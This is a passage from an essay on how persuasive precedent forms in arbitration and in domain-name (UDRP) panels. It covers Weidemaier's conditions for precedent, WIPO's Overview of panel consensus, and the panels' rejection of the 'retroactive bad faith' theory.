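# Persuasive precedent in private dispute resolution: domain-name panels, arbitration and the norms of AI developers

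## What precedent means when earlier decisions do not bind

Private dispute resolution means settling legal disputes without going to a state court. Its best-known form is arbitration, in which two parties agree, usually in a contract signed long before any dispute arises, that one or three private individuals will decide their disputes. These arbitrators hear both sides and issue a decision called an award, which the winner can ask a court to enforce if the loser does not comply. Cotton and diamond traders use arbitration, as do unions and employers, and foreign investors who claim that a government has mistreated them. Other private systems are similar to arbitration but not quite the same, such as the panels of experts that decide trademark owners' claims to internet domain names.

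Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States must follow certain earlier decisions, especially those of higher courts, under the doctrine of stare decisis. Private systems rarely have such a doctrine, but in some of them decision-makers still cite one another constantly and reach fairly consistent results. They rely on persuasive precedent, meaning earlier decisions that a later decision-maker may follow for their reasoning or for the sake of consistency, but need not. When decision-makers cite and mostly follow a whole body of such decisions, that body amounts to quasi-precedent, even though no rule makes it binding. Legal scholars were slow to ask why this happens in some systems and not in others. Weidemaier (2010) complained in *Toward a Theory of Precedent in Arbitration* that they too often treated arbitration as a single thing that either could or could not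 produce precedent.

### Why one award does not bind the next

A judge holds an office in a hierarchy, while an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement and ends with their dispute. The parties normally cannot appeal the arbitrator's reading of the law. If one of them challenges the award in court, the court will generally ask whether the procedure was fair and whether the arbitrator kept within the contract, but will not review the merits. Many parties prefer this because they want the dispute to be over. But it also means that two tribunals can read the same clause in opposite ways, with no higher body to decide which was wrong.

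The founders of these systems have usually not adopted stare decisis by other means either. The 1965 convention that created ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, makes an award binding on the parties, which Weidemaier reads as possibly implying that it binds nobody else. During the negotiations in December 1964, a delegate asked whether awards would become precedents in later cases and was told only that many awards would probably become public anyway.

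### Four things that lawyers call precedent

Writers on arbitration often leave the word undefined, and at least four different things can hide under it.

One is the binding rule from above. Once an appeal court has ruled on a point of law, the trial courts beneath it must apply the ruling whether they agree with it or not. Arbitration cannot have this kind of precedent without a hierarchy. (Even in courts its grip may be looser than it sounds. Weidemaier points out that most disputes fall under several competing rules, each binding in its own sphere, which leaves the lower judge some room to choose.)

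A court may also respect its own past decisions. A supreme court can overrule itself, but it ordinarily keeps to what it held before unless it sees a strong reason to change. This practice requires a lasting institution, because a tribunal formed for a single case has no earlier decisions of its own to follow. The nearest equivalent is an individual arbitrator who tries to rule the same way she did last time.

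Jurisprudence constante is the civil-law idea that a long line of consistent decisions carries great weight, although no single decision binds. An ICSID tribunal came close to this idea in *Saipem v. Bangladesh* (2007). The tribunal held that previous decisions did not bind it, but that it had a duty to adopt the solutions established in a series of consistent cases unless there were compelling grounds not to.

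Finally, a single decision can have persuasive authority. An American federal trial judge does not have to follow another federal trial judge's opinion, but she may adopt its result if she finds the reasoning good.

Persuasive precedent is easy to confuse with jurisprudence constante. *Arbitral Jurisprudence in International Commercial Arbitration*, a Wolters Kluwer post that argues for publishing awards systematically, uses "persuasive precedent" to mean an arbitrator's tendency to accept what a significant number of past awards have consistently decided. On this account, one or two well-reasoned awards can only illustrate a tribunal's argument, but five or six to the same effect start to compel. This is jurisprudence constante, because the weight comes from the number of awards rather than their reasoning. A bad answer that several tribunals happen to give early on may then become settled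 simply because others copy it, whereas a better argument could displace it at any time if weight came from reasons.

Precedent that works only by persuasion constrains arbitrators very little. Weidemaier observes that an arbitrator who follows only the awards she thinks correct would have reached the same results without them, except where they brought a rule to her attention. An earlier award constrains her when its existence gives her a reason to follow it, even if she doubts that it is correct. Weidemaier's example comes from American labor arbitration, where many arbitrators accept that an employee who believes an order breaches the union contract must normally obey first and complain afterwards. An arbitrator who doubts this rule may still apply it, because employers have relied on it in disciplining staff and because the last employee in this position lost.

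### Weidemaier's test: observable relevance

Weidemaier says arbitration generates precedent if awards have some "observable relevance" to what participants in the system later do, whether or not the awards constrain them. Parties might arrange their business around a rule from a past award, lawyers might build arguments on it, or arbitrators might cite it to justify a decision. He chose this definition because most writers on the subject already use something like it without saying so, and because the benefits of precedent depend on people being able to see it. A trader cannot plan around a rule she has never heard of, and a losing party can take little comfort in equal treatment if nobody can show how earlier losers fared.

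He illustrates what the definition leaves out by imagining arbitrators who give no explanations and show their awards only to the parties. They might still remember their own decisions and try to be consistent, and those who sit in panels of three might tell one another about earlier cases. Such a system could be meaningfully precedential even though its awards would show no sign of precedent. He notes that the model approximates arbitration among members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, a trading exchange that Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes in detail.

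At the time of her study, the club had about 2,000 members, all of whom had agreed to submit their diamond-trade disputes with one another to its arbitrators. The arbitrators made no findings of fact and wrote no reasons. If the loser paid promptly, the club officially kept even the existence of the arbitration secret. If he did not, it posted his picture in the clubroom and notified diamond exchanges around the world. The club had an appeals board of five members who had not heard the original case, but it too could decide without findings. Such an appeal could correct a result, but it gave later arbitrators and dealers no statement of the rule.

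This hardly mattered in simple disputes, where the club's bylaws or well-known custom supplied the answer. In complicated ones, according to Bernstein, past decisions were a poor guide to future ones, and dealers complained that arbitrators tended to split the difference. In one case, a dealer sold a stone without disclosing a new treatment that hid its flaws. The arbitrators undid the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer would not have thought to ask about it. They meant to fine later offenders very heavily, and one arbitrator wanted to write an opinion explaining this. Without one, a dealer who heard the result through gossip could easily have concluded that the club did not much mind. Any unwritten precedent in New York did little for the people who most needed to know the rule.

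Other diamond exchanges had by then relaxed their secrecy and published the principles behind novel decisions, with names and identifying facts removed. Their world federation proposed a database of these principles to make awards more uniform and to prevent forum shopping, in which a party takes its case to whichever eligible body it expects to rule in its favor.

Observable practice is an imperfect test of precedent because most of the available evidence consists of citation counts, and a citation does not prove that the earlier award changed anything. Weidemaier acknowledges that arbitrators may cite past awards as cover, to show future clients that they belong to the mainstream. A high citation rate therefore shows that participants treat past awards as worth citing, but further evidence is needed to show that similar cases are decided alike.

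### The case against private precedent

The main theoretical objection to precedent in private arbitration concerns who would pay for it. *Legal Precedent*, an early economic analysis of case law by Landes and Posner, treats past decisions as a stock of capital that provides information about what the law is. This stock loses value as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee, so it needs new investment. Taxpayers fund that investment in public courts, but in private arbitration the two disputants would have to fund it, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

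Suppose that written reasons add $10,000 to the arbitrators' bill and that forty later traders would each save $1,000 by knowing the rule. The trade as a whole would be $30,000 better off. But the disputants cannot charge the forty traders, because nobody owns a precedent, so they have no motive to pay for more than a bare result. Weidemaier credits the classic version of this argument to the same two writers' later article on adjudication as a private good (1979).

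The way arbitration usually works raises two further objections. Awards may be secret, and a contract may also forbid their reuse. Around 2010, for example, Verizon Wireless's customer agreement limited each award to its own case and barred its use in any other, except to enforce it. Conflicting awards can also persist indefinitely, because there is neither an appeal court nor stare decisis.

Weidemaier answers the incentive argument by saying that parties often buy reasoned awards for their own purposes. A loser who can see that the arbitrator considered her arguments is more likely to pay. An arbitrator who has to write an explanation may decide with more care, and a court asked to enforce the award can see the reasoning behind it. Arbitrators like writing reasons because good awards advertise their services, and some American courts require reasons where a claim rests on a statute. The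 rule that later parties can use is then a by-product that the original disputants have already paid for. This seems right, but it explains only why reasoned awards exist. Someone must still pay lawyers to search past awards and argue from them, and pay arbitrators to read the result.

He also has a partial answer on conflict. Arbitrators depend on being chosen again, so if most users of a system want a particular rule, arbitrators who refuse to apply it will lose work. That pressure can produce consistency without any appeal, but only where users agree on what they want. When employers want one rule and unions want the opposite, it pushes arbitrators toward consistency only as far as both sides value consistency itself.

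### Three conditions under which precedent arises anyway

Weidemaier identifies three considerations that help to explain why some systems develop precedent and others do not. The most basic is structural: awards must give reasons, and participants must have access to the awards. He makes access the requirement, rather than publication, because a small circle of arbitrators and law firms who meet in case after case can know the past awards without anyone printing them. Such a circle can therefore sustain precedent on memory alone, but the system will need publication once it grows and newcomers arrive. Publishing awards without reasons should not produce precedent, and American securities arbitration bears this out. Its awards were public, but Jennifer Johnson examined customer cases closed in 2003 and 2004 and found that fewer than 5 percent gave even a brief explanation. In one dispute,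 the parties together cited twenty earlier awards, none of which explained why the kind of firm involved was or was not liable. The arbitrators wrote out their own reasons in the hope that others would do the same, but unreasoned awards remained the norm.

Some scholars come close to treating reasoned, published awards as sufficient for precedent to develop. Weidemaier doubts it, because parties will pay to argue from past awards only if they get something in return. His second consideration is therefore that precedent must fill gaps in the law the state supplies, or replace that law for parties who want their own rules. On this view, arbitrators would cite statutes and court decisions rather than one another where those already answer most questions. Past awards would matter most on questions that courts seldom reach, such as arbitral procedure, and on standard wording that recurs across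 many contracts or treaties. They would matter least in disputes that turn on peculiar facts. This would explain why commercial arbitrators, who mostly apply well-developed national law, cite past awards much less often than investment tribunals do. It also fits American disputes over class actions, in which one claimant represents a large group. Many contracts adopted arbitration rules that allowed class actions but also contained terms that seemed to conflict with those rules, such as a promise of privacy. Courts rarely ruled on the conflict, and arbitrators often cited one another's awards when they faced it.

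The third consideration is whether participants accept arbitrators as makers of law. An arbitrator who relies on past awards may seem to be handing someone else the job, when the parties hired her for her own judgment. Weidemaier compares two kinds of workplace arbitration to show when that risk is worth taking. Labor arbitrators interpret contracts between unions and employers, and courts typically do not hear disputes about those contracts, so the arbitrators' case law has little competition from judges'. Employment arbitrators hear claims by individual workers, many of them under discrimination statutes that courts regularly interpret, so an arbitrator who cited other arbitrators over the courts might seem to be usurping the courts' role. Weidemaier expects employment arbitrators to cite judges instead, even where arbitrators' awards are reasoned and searchable. ICSID is close to the opposite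 case. Critics attacked its tribunals as inconsistent and biased towards investors, and because most investment disputes go to arbitration, the tribunals had no more respected body of law to rely on. Engaging carefully with past awards was a way to answer that criticism.

Weidemaier offers these as hypotheses, and the employment example does not test them cleanly. In employment cases, courts both fill the gaps and hold the authority, so the second and third conditions fail together, and an absence of precedent would not show which one mattered. A better test would be a system whose decision-makers face few competing court rulings but have little standing as lawmakers, or the reverse. He also suspects that attitudes outlast their causes, so that people used to seeing arbitrators only as settlers of disputes may reject precedent even on procedural questions where it would help them, while a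 profession used to citing awards may keep citing them in statutory cases where courts have the better claim to authority.

The three conditions do not address whether the resulting rules are good, a question Weidemaier deliberately sets aside. He notes that private parties are unlikely to pay for rules that seriously disadvantage them, and that a company or law firm that appears repeatedly learns of awards that a first-time claimant never sees. Precedent can therefore be well established in a private system and still favor those who use the system most.

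## How domain-name panels reached consensus and WIPO recorded it

Registering a domain name is cheap, and nobody checks beforehand whether the name contains another company's trademark. Some people register such names to sell them to the trademark's owner or to draw the owner's customers to their own site. This is called cybersquatting. Since 1999, trademark owners have been able to challenge such registrations outside the courts under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN, the Californian corporation that oversees generic endings such as .com, adopted the policy on the recommendation of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Organizations approved by ICANN, called providers, administer the cases, and panels of one or three independent experts decide them.

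WIPO, itself a provider, handled over 6,200 domain-name cases in 2025, more than in any earlier year, bringing its total to over 80,000. (Both figures include disputes under some national endings, such as .co and .au.) The five providers together issued 8,476 UDRP decisions that year, covering 13,739 domain names, according to GigaLaw's *WIPO Tackles .uk Disputes*. By early 2017 nearly 500 experts of some 65 nationalities had decided WIPO's cases. Earlier decisions do not bind any provider's panels, and the UDRP has no appeal body to bring them into line, yet the panels mostly agree on recurring questions.

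### From the registration contract to the decision

The UDRP rests on contract, as arbitration does, but the parties to a dispute have usually never dealt with each other. A customer who wants a domain name signs a registration agreement with a registrar, a company that sells names, and the agreement incorporates the Policy. She accepts that anyone who claims a trademark may bring her before a panel, and she cannot negotiate this term. Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), the registrar may later change the terms with ICANN's permission, and a customer who objects can only give up the name, without a refund.

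The trademark owner, called the complainant, starts a case by filing a complaint with an approved provider of its choice. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) then give the registrar two business days to lock the name so that the holder cannot transfer it. The provider forwards the complaint to the holder, now the respondent, who has 20 days to answer and can have four more on request. The rules provide for one round of written argument and no procedure for compelling the other side to produce documents. One panelist from the provider's published list decides the case unless either side asks for three. The complainant pays, but the parties share the cost if only the respondent asked for three. If the respondent does not answer, the panel ordinarily decides on the complaint alone.

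To win, the complainant must prove all of three elements:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The respondent has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The respondent registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The Policy adds a few examples. Evidence of bad faith includes registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner for more than it cost, or attracting visitors for profit by making them think the trademark owner runs the site. A respondent can show a legitimate interest by proving, for instance, that she was preparing a genuine business under the name before she heard of the dispute, or that people commonly know her by it. Both lists are open-ended. ICANN left almost everything else to the panels, including what counts as confusing and what happens when nobody uses the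 name.

A panel can only order the registrar to cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, and cannot award damages. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the order. If the respondent sues the complainant within that time, in a court that the complainant has accepted in advance, the registrar leaves the name where it is until the lawsuit ends. Either side may also go to court before or after the panel proceeding. A national court owes the panel no deference and hears the matter afresh under its own law. Sorkin (2001), himself a panelist, observed early on that registrants had gone to court in a small but significant number of cases.

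ICANN also requires providers to publish every decision in full online, with redactions only in exceptional cases. This removes much of the difficulty that Landes and Posner saw in private precedent, since a UDRP complainant cannot buy a secret decision. The system also meets Weidemaier's other conditions fairly well. The Policy leaves many gaps, and panels seldom fill them from national law, because the parties often come from different countries and the Policy supplies its own rules. No court regularly issues authoritative interpretations of the UDRP that would make the panels' own interpretations unnecessary.

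### How the panels came to agree

Panels at first disagreed about whether dealers who sold a company's genuine goods could use its trademark in their domain names. In *Motorola v. NewGate* (2000) a divided panel ordered the transfer of such a name, and WIPO later cited the case for the view that a right to resell goods does not include a right to use the trademark as a web address. In *Oki Data v. ASD* (2001) another panel let the dealer keep the name. Under the conditions associated with that case, a dealer has a legitimate interest if she actually sells the goods, sells only those goods on the site, discloses her true relationship with the trademark's owner and does not try to corner the market in similar names. Panels also disagreed about whether to read additional arguments that the parties sent without being asked. American panelists tended to disagree with the others about sites that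 criticize a trademark's owner.

Other questions had an answer almost from the start, because later panels could use one that an early panel had given. In *Telstra v. Nuclear Marshmallows*, one of the first cases of 2000, the respondent did not reply and had put nothing on the website. An empty page does not easily fit the third element's requirement of bad-faith use. The panel nevertheless inferred bad faith from the circumstances, above all because the trademark was so well known that the panel could not conceive of an innocent purpose. Panels have applied this doctrine of "passive holding" ever since, although it stretches the Policy's wording and comes from an undefended case.

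Levine's *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built* describes a smaller group of panelists who wrote well-reasoned, authoritative decisions and a larger group who adopted them. Levine does not think less of the larger group, because its members turned good decisions into consensus by repeating them and refused to repeat some theories that were later discredited. He says some panelists were "going separate ways" from 2000 to about 2014, so the consensus took much longer to form than the first few settled questions might suggest.

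Panelists also used their decisions to argue for consistency. The panel in an early case that the camera maker Nikon brought against Technilab did so, and in *Pantaloon v. RareNames* (2010) a panel described the body of earlier decisions as "strongly persuasive", though not binding. Because that description applies to the whole body of decisions, it is closer to jurisprudence constante than to the persuasive force of any single well-argued case.

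In October 2004 WIPO convened a meeting of its panelists in Geneva, where they welcomed the idea of a written overview of their positions. WIPO released the overview in March 2005 (Schwimmer Legal, 2005). Its stated purpose was to identify consensus as far as possible and so "maximize the consistency of the UDRP system".

### Four editions of the Overview

In its Overview, WIPO lists questions with short answers and cites decisions that support them. The consensus view is the answer that most panels give. WIPO has revised the Overview three times.

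| Edition | Released | Questions | Decisions cited | Panelists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2005 | 26 | over 100 | over 80 |
| 2.0 | March 2011 | 46 | 380 | 180 |
| 3.0 | May 2017 | 64 | over 800 at release, later almost 1,000 | over 250 at release, later over 265 |
| 3.1 | February 2026 | 64 | over 1,400 | nearly 300 |

The two sets of figures for 3.0 come from CircleID's *WIPO UDRP Overview Gets Bigger and Better* (2017), which reported the release, and from the text WIPO has kept online since. The number of decisions cited per panelist has risen from a little over one in version 1.0 to between four and five in version 3.1. Experienced panelists have more decisions to cite, but the trend fits Levine's picture of a fairly small group whose reasoning the rest adopt.

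For the first edition, WIPO drew on the 7,000 cases it had administered through February 2005. Its staff chose the questions and evaluated the opinions, and some of the most experienced panelists then reviewed the text informally and supported its publication. WIPO labeled most of the answers "consensus view", but where panels disagreed, it set out a majority and a minority view or two competing views, with decisions under each. This let a lawyer with a weak case see whether any panel had accepted her argument.

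Version 2.0 took a year and a half, according to O'Raghallaigh in *The domain-dispute bible updated*, and it too explained the several positions where panels lacked consensus. For version 3.0, WIPO reviewed thousands of newer decisions, presented the consensus views at its panelists' meetings through 2016, and again had experienced panelists contribute and comment. Conventus Law (2017) pointed out that this version no longer clearly separated differing panel views. It reads more like a code, so it is easier to use, but readers learn less about how many panels dissented and why.

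WIPO announced Version 3.1, a lighter revision, on February 17, 2026. It said the earlier consensus views had largely held up and needed only specific adjustments. The new version added hundreds of citations and rewrote passages on topics such as passive holding and dictionary words, but kept the same 64 questions.

Some consensus views changed between the first edition and the latest, even though ICANN has not rewritten the three elements. In 2005 WIPO reported a consensus that the test for confusing similarity compares the trademark with the domain name "to determine the likelihood of confusion". The latest edition describes the test as different from likelihood of confusion in trademark law, and narrower. The website's content was irrelevant to the comparison in 2005. Panels still usually disregard it, but now sometimes use it to confirm that the respondent was aiming at the trademark.

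Sometimes the minority view prevailed. The first edition gave as the majority view that a company licensed to use a trademark could in most circumstances bring a complaint, and as the minority view, based on a single decision from 2000, that a company with a non-exclusive license could not. WIPO now reports that exclusive licensees have standing, while non-exclusive licensees typically do not unless the owner clearly authorizes them. Later panels found the distinction in the 2000 decision useful, so the weight of a view did not depend only on the number of decisions behind it.

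### What a panel owes to earlier panels

Section 4.1 of the Overview deals with precedent. In 2005 the question was "What deference should be owed to past UDRP decisions", and the answer was that the UDRP does not operate on a strict doctrine of precedent, but panels consider it desirable to be consistent with earlier decisions on similar facts. WIPO cited three decisions in support, from 2001, 2004 and 2005. The complainant lost in the 2004 case, *PAA Laboratories v. Printing Arts America*, so consistency did not always favor trademark owners.

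In the current version, the question is what deference "is owed" to earlier decisions. The text rules out only a strict doctrine of *binding* precedent, and it describes predictability as important for the credibility of the whole system, where the 2005 text had called consistency desirable. It also describes panels noting that the facts of an earlier case are similar, or identifying what distinguishes the case before them, as a common-law judge would. Panels are also supposed to stay flexible enough to deal with changes in how people use the internet.

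WIPO justifies deference to earlier panels on the ground that parties should be able to anticipate the result, not that those panels were probably right. That reason applies even to a panelist who thinks the earlier panels were wrong. Weidemaier found this kind of constraint missing where arbitrators follow only the awards they agree with. Some panelists already write with later cases in mind. A complaint fails if any one of the three elements is missing, so a panel could stop once it finds one missing, but WIPO notes that some go on to rule on all three to guide future parties and panels.

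Section 4.1 leaves open several points that a real doctrine of precedent would have to settle. It does not specify how many decisions give a line of cases weight, distinguish WIPO decisions from those of other providers, or offer guidance to a panelist who is convinced that the consensus is mistaken. The *Saipem* tribunal at least required compelling grounds for departing from a consistent line of awards. A UDRP panelist has only the general advice to strive for consistency and must decide for herself how hard to try.

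### How a summary that binds nobody settles an easy question

Suppose a company sells kettles under the registered trademark Brindlow. A stranger registers brindlowkettles.com and opens a shop there that sells fakes under the Brindlow logo. The company files a complaint and attaches its trademark certificate. According to the Overview, a national registration is normally enough to show that the complainant has rights in a trademark, so the company has already met half of the first element.

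The other half, confusing similarity, needs little argument, even though the stranger added a word. UDRP panels put the trademark and the domain name side by side and check whether the trademark is recognizable in the name. In an ordinary trademark lawsuit, the parties might fight at length over how consumers understand the whole phrase, how strong the trademark is and which goods each side sells. Under section 1.8 of the Overview, adding other terms, whether descriptive, geographical, pejorative or meaningless, does not prevent a finding of confusing similarity, and under section 1.11 panels ignore the ".com". The complainant's lawyer can cite these sections in one paragraph, and the panelist can agree in another.

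The respondent could object that the Overview does not bind the panel, and that a careful shopper would not confuse the two names. In 2000 a similar objection could still succeed. The panel in *Lockheed Martin v. Parisi* refused to transfer names that joined the company's trademark to an insult, and in 2005 WIPO recorded as a minority view that users were unlikely to connect such names with the company. Today the respondent would have to persuade a panelist to break with a settled line of cases, and she would gain only a point on a threshold question. If she has a real defense, such as being an honest dealer in Brindlow kettles, it belongs under the second element. The Overview settles the point because a sensible respondent no longer finds it worth arguing.

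The second and third elements take more evidence. It is hard for a company to prove that a stranger has no legitimate interest in a name, so panels require only a plausible initial case, after which the respondent must produce evidence of her own. If she produces none, the complainant wins on that element. The fake shop shows bad faith because it attracts customers for profit by passing itself off as Brindlow's. The respondent does not lose merely because she fails to reply, but the panel may draw inferences from her silence. The panel orders the transfer, and the registrar carries it out unless she sues within ten business days.

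This example makes the Overview look somewhat better than it is. Panels could agree about added words partly because they had made the first element a test of standing, which asks only whether the complainant has enough of a stake to be heard. CircleID (2017) noted that this reading was already in version 2.0, while the explicit reference to names that contain an entire trademark was new in 3.0. This reading left the hard questions, such as whether the added word suggests an honest use or a fraud, to the second and third elements, where the facts vary more and a general answer helps less.

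### Who decides what the consensus is

WIPO recommended the UDRP, administers cases under it, trains panelists and compiles the summary of their views. In the introductions to the first and third editions, WIPO sets no threshold at which a common view becomes a consensus and does not count the decisions on each side. Version 3.1 cites some 1,400 decisions out of more than 80,000 cases, and WIPO picks the ones it regards as representative. Anyone can check the selection, since the decisions are public and WIPO offers a full-text search and a legal index, but checking even one contested question would take a great deal of work.

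The sharpest complaint came from the Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which represents people who invest in domain names. *ICA Applauds WIPO for Removing Misguided Retroactive Bad Faith* (CircleID, 2017) criticized a theory associated with the *Octogen* decisions, that bad-faith use could make up for an innocent registration years earlier. According to the ICA, version 2.0 of the Overview had given this theory undeserved legitimacy and caused considerable damage, because panelists widely consult the Overview. WIPO dropped the guidance in version 3.0, but that came six years later, and panelists who relied on version 2.0 in the meantime had reason to think they were following their colleagues.

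WIPO generally replies that the panels, not WIPO, decide cases, that neither the Overview nor earlier decisions bind them, and that each party remains responsible for arguing its own case. WIPO also acknowledges that panelists may differ on some issues, and it has had experienced panelists review each edition. This is a fair answer to the charge that WIPO invents the rules, but a weaker one to the charge that it can influence how panels settle an open question, because the reviewers were WIPO panelists and their comments were informal. WIPO also has an interest in showing that the system is stable. In the introduction to version 3.0 of the Overview, it warned that the "fabric of UDRP jurisprudence" could easily tear, and hoped that the Overview would guide ICANN's coming review of the Policy.

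Still, the ICA has since come some way toward WIPO's view. In a joint review, WIPO and ICA (2025) described the UDRP, as expressed in the Overview's account of panels' consensus views, as a careful balance between trademark owners and registrants. The ICA was unlikely to criticize WIPO bluntly in a joint report, but as a body that represents registrants, it would have had little reason to agree to that description if it still believed that the Overview misled panels on important points.

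The Overview also covers only WIPO's cases. Even if all of WIPO's roughly 6,200 cases in 2025 had led to a UDRP decision, more than 2,000 of that year's 8,476 decisions would have come from other providers. Panelists for those providers may cite the Overview, and some people sit for several providers, but WIPO does not claim to have surveyed the other providers' decisions. Reformers have proposed a summary that covers all providers. According to Petosevic's *WIPO and ICA Publish Final UDRP Report*, the joint review also recommended smaller steps, including a common section-by-section format for decisions and naming panelists who dissent. Both would make it easier to see how widely panelists agree.

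Many respondents never reply, which affects the quality of the panels' agreement more than its extent. If a hundred panels accept the same proposition, but only the trademark owner's lawyer addressed it in most of those cases, the hundred decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. WIPO answers that respondents who default do not automatically lose, since the complainant must still prove its case, and that some panels have ruled for respondents who never appeared. This gives the individual respondent some protection, but the panel still doesn't hear the argument an opposing lawyer would have made against the rule itself. *Reinvigorating Human Rights in Internet Governance* (Zalnieriute, 2020) examines the procedure from the standpoint of due process. An obvious place to begin such an examination is the combination of a short deadline, one round of argument and a respondent who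 may not have a lawyer.

WIPO reports that it is now uncommon to find a case without a citation to the Overview, so the next edition will rest on decisions that the last edition helped to shape. This feedback is harmless and even useful if WIPO reinforces a consensus only once panels have plainly reached it, which is how CircleID's *Dead Ends* (2019) describes its role. But a hundred new decisions that follow section 1.8 are not a hundred independent judgments that the section is right. Weidemaier's caution about citation counts applies here, because a citation may show that the panelist was persuaded, or only that she needed a reference for a point nobody disputed.

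Complainants have a further reason to follow the Overview. If a panel finds that a complaint was brought in bad faith, it must say so in its decision, and this is called a finding of reverse domain name hijacking. WIPO's list of grounds on which panels have made this finding includes unreasonably ignoring established precedent, notably as captured in the Overview, unless the circumstances justify an alternative argument. The UDRP attaches no fine to the finding, but trademark lawyers want their clients to avoid it. Respondents who ignore precedent face nothing similar. That seems right, since the complainant chose to start the case, but the risk to complainants makes the Overview a little less optional than its introduction suggests.

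In *Designing Non-National Systems* (2001), written before any Overview existed, Laurence Helfer and Graeme Dinwoodie analyzed the UDRP as a hybrid that borrows from courts, arbitration and ministerial decision-making (officials applying clear rules with little discretion). Each model has its own checks on the people who decide, and they worried that a hybrid might take over the powers without the checks. The UDRP's development fits that worry. Unlike courts, the UDRP has no appeals. In arbitration both sides usually agree to the forum, whereas a UDRP registrant accepts standard terms and the complainant then picks the provider. Panels also went beyond applying clear rules when they developed passive holding and the conditions for dealers.

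The Overview partly makes up for this. Parties can compare a panel's decision with it, and a panelist who departs from it will probably feel obliged to explain why. But a panelist who explains badly faces no reversal, and there is no outside body to correct a mistaken consensus. National courts cannot easily do this, because a judge who hears a domain-name dispute afresh applies national law. She can return the name to the registrant, but that does not change the panels' reading of the Policy.

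## Two disputed questions: later bad faith and criticism sites

No appeal body or court corrects the panels' reading of the Policy, so the panels have to correct one another. In 2009 a panelist proposed a new reading of the bad-faith requirement, and most other panelists declined to follow it. Panels have disagreed for much longer about whether a critic may use a company's exact trademark as a domain name, and they may still not have settled the question.

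### How a good registration could turn bad

To win on the third element, a complainant must prove that the respondent registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith. ICANN chose the word "and" deliberately. While it was turning WIPO's proposals into the Policy, trademark owners asked it to cover names either registered or used in bad faith, and noncommercial users asked it to narrow the definition of abuse. ICANN's staff rejected both requests, according to CircleID's *Emergence and Consolidation of a Jurisprudence of Domain Names* (2018).

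Suppose a woman registers larkfield.com in 2002 for her family's farm. In 2008 an unrelated company begins selling software under the trademark Larkfield, and a year later she replaces the farm's pages with advertisements for the company's competitors. She is now using the name in bad faith, but she cannot have been targeting the trademark in 2002, because it did not exist yet. On the ordinary reading the complaint fails, and the company has to sue her in a national court if it wants the name.

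M. Scott Donahey, who decided the first UDRP case in January 2000, thought the Policy let a panel order a transfer in some cases where the domain name had been registered innocently. He set out this reading on July 3, 2009, in *City Views v. Moniker*, a dispute over mummygold.com, but the facts did not allow a transfer, according to the Internet Commerce Association's *The Rise and Fall of the UDRP Theory of ‘Retroactive Bad Faith’*. On August 19 he applied it in WIPO's *Octogen Pharmacal Company, Inc. v. Domains By Proxy, Inc* (2009), which concerned octogen.com and octogenpharmacal.com, and ordered the transfer.

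The reading rested mainly on paragraph 2 of the Policy, headed "Your Representations", in which every registrant promises not to knowingly use the name in violation of any applicable laws or regulations. Donahey concluded from this promise that a panel may "retroactively" deem a good-faith registration to have been in bad faith if the registrant later uses the name in a way that breaks the promise. His rule is quoted on iplegalcorner, the blog of the law firm Levine Samuel.

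The obvious weakness of this argument is that someone who makes a promise sincerely and breaks it seven years later did not lie when she made it. Besides, if abusive use were enough to make the registration abusive, ICANN would have had no reason to require complainants to prove bad-faith registration separately.

A second argument relied on the Policy's fourth example of bad faith, attracting visitors for profit by creating confusion with the trademark. National Law Review's *Retroactive Bad Faith* reports that the *City Views* panel pointed out that this example "focuses entirely on use" and ignores the registrant's intent at registration. This is a better argument, because ICANN put the example on a list illustrating the third element. But the list only describes kinds of evidence, and proof that the respondent registered the name before the trademark existed can outweigh them.

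Donahey also thought that *Telstra* and the Policy's own language gave panels a basis to "broaden their position" on bad-faith registration. In *Telstra*, a 2000 case, the panel found that a respondent who did nothing with a name could still be using it in bad faith. Donahey seems to have reasoned that if panels could read "used" broadly, they could read "registered" broadly as well. But the *Telstra* panel's broad reading reached a registrant who could have had no innocent purpose when he took the name, whereas the *Octogen* reading would reach registrants who had one.

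### How other panels answered

Two or three other panelists endorsed the reading, one of them in *Ville de Paris v. Salient Properties* in December 2009. WIPO later named *Parvi* and *Jappy* alongside *Mummygold* and *Octogen*. In iplegalcorner's *Registration in Good Faith; Subsequent Change of Use = “Retroactive Bad Faith”* (January 7, 2010), Levine Samuel objected that the new reading treated the "and" in the Policy as an "or".

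*Torus Insurance v. Torus Computer Resources* followed three days later, and iplegalcorner (2010) identified it as the first detailed critique by another panel. According to the blog, if the reading took hold, a registrant would have to keep to her original purpose or answer for changing it. That would have worried people who hold large numbers of names for resale, since any of those names might later match a new company's trademark.

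In *Eastman Sporto v. Jim and Kenny* (March 2010), a panel built on the theory by proposing to find cybersquatting where a registrant renewed a name after learning of the complainant's rights. Because registrations expire, this would eventually have exposed nearly every old name to such a finding. Other panels did not adopt the proposal. WIPO reported in 2017 that renewal by the same registrant is not enough to show registration in bad faith, whatever she promised under paragraph 2. If she sells the name, though, panels look at the buyer's motives when he acquired it. In the Larkfield example, a speculator who bought larkfield.com from the farmer in 2009 could therefore lose it, although the farmer could not.

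The question was still open in October 2010, when a WIPO panel held that bad faith must exist at the time of registration. TheDomains' *WIPO Panel Finds Bad Faith Must Exist At The Time Of Registration* (2010) welcomed the decision but complained that panelists still disagreed on such a basic point. A complainant who relied on retroactive bad faith could win or lose depending on which panelist the provider appointed.

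### What did the correcting

In version 3.0 of its Overview, dated May 2017, WIPO reported that later panels had not followed *Octogen*, decided nearly eight years before. Most of the correction happened much earlier, as WIPO dated the retroactive cases to 2009 and 2010. As late as September 2013, however, the panel in *Guru Denim v. abu-Harb* described the retroactive reading only as "not universally accepted", according to CircleID in *Dead Ends*. This mild wording suggests that a complainant could still hope to revive it.

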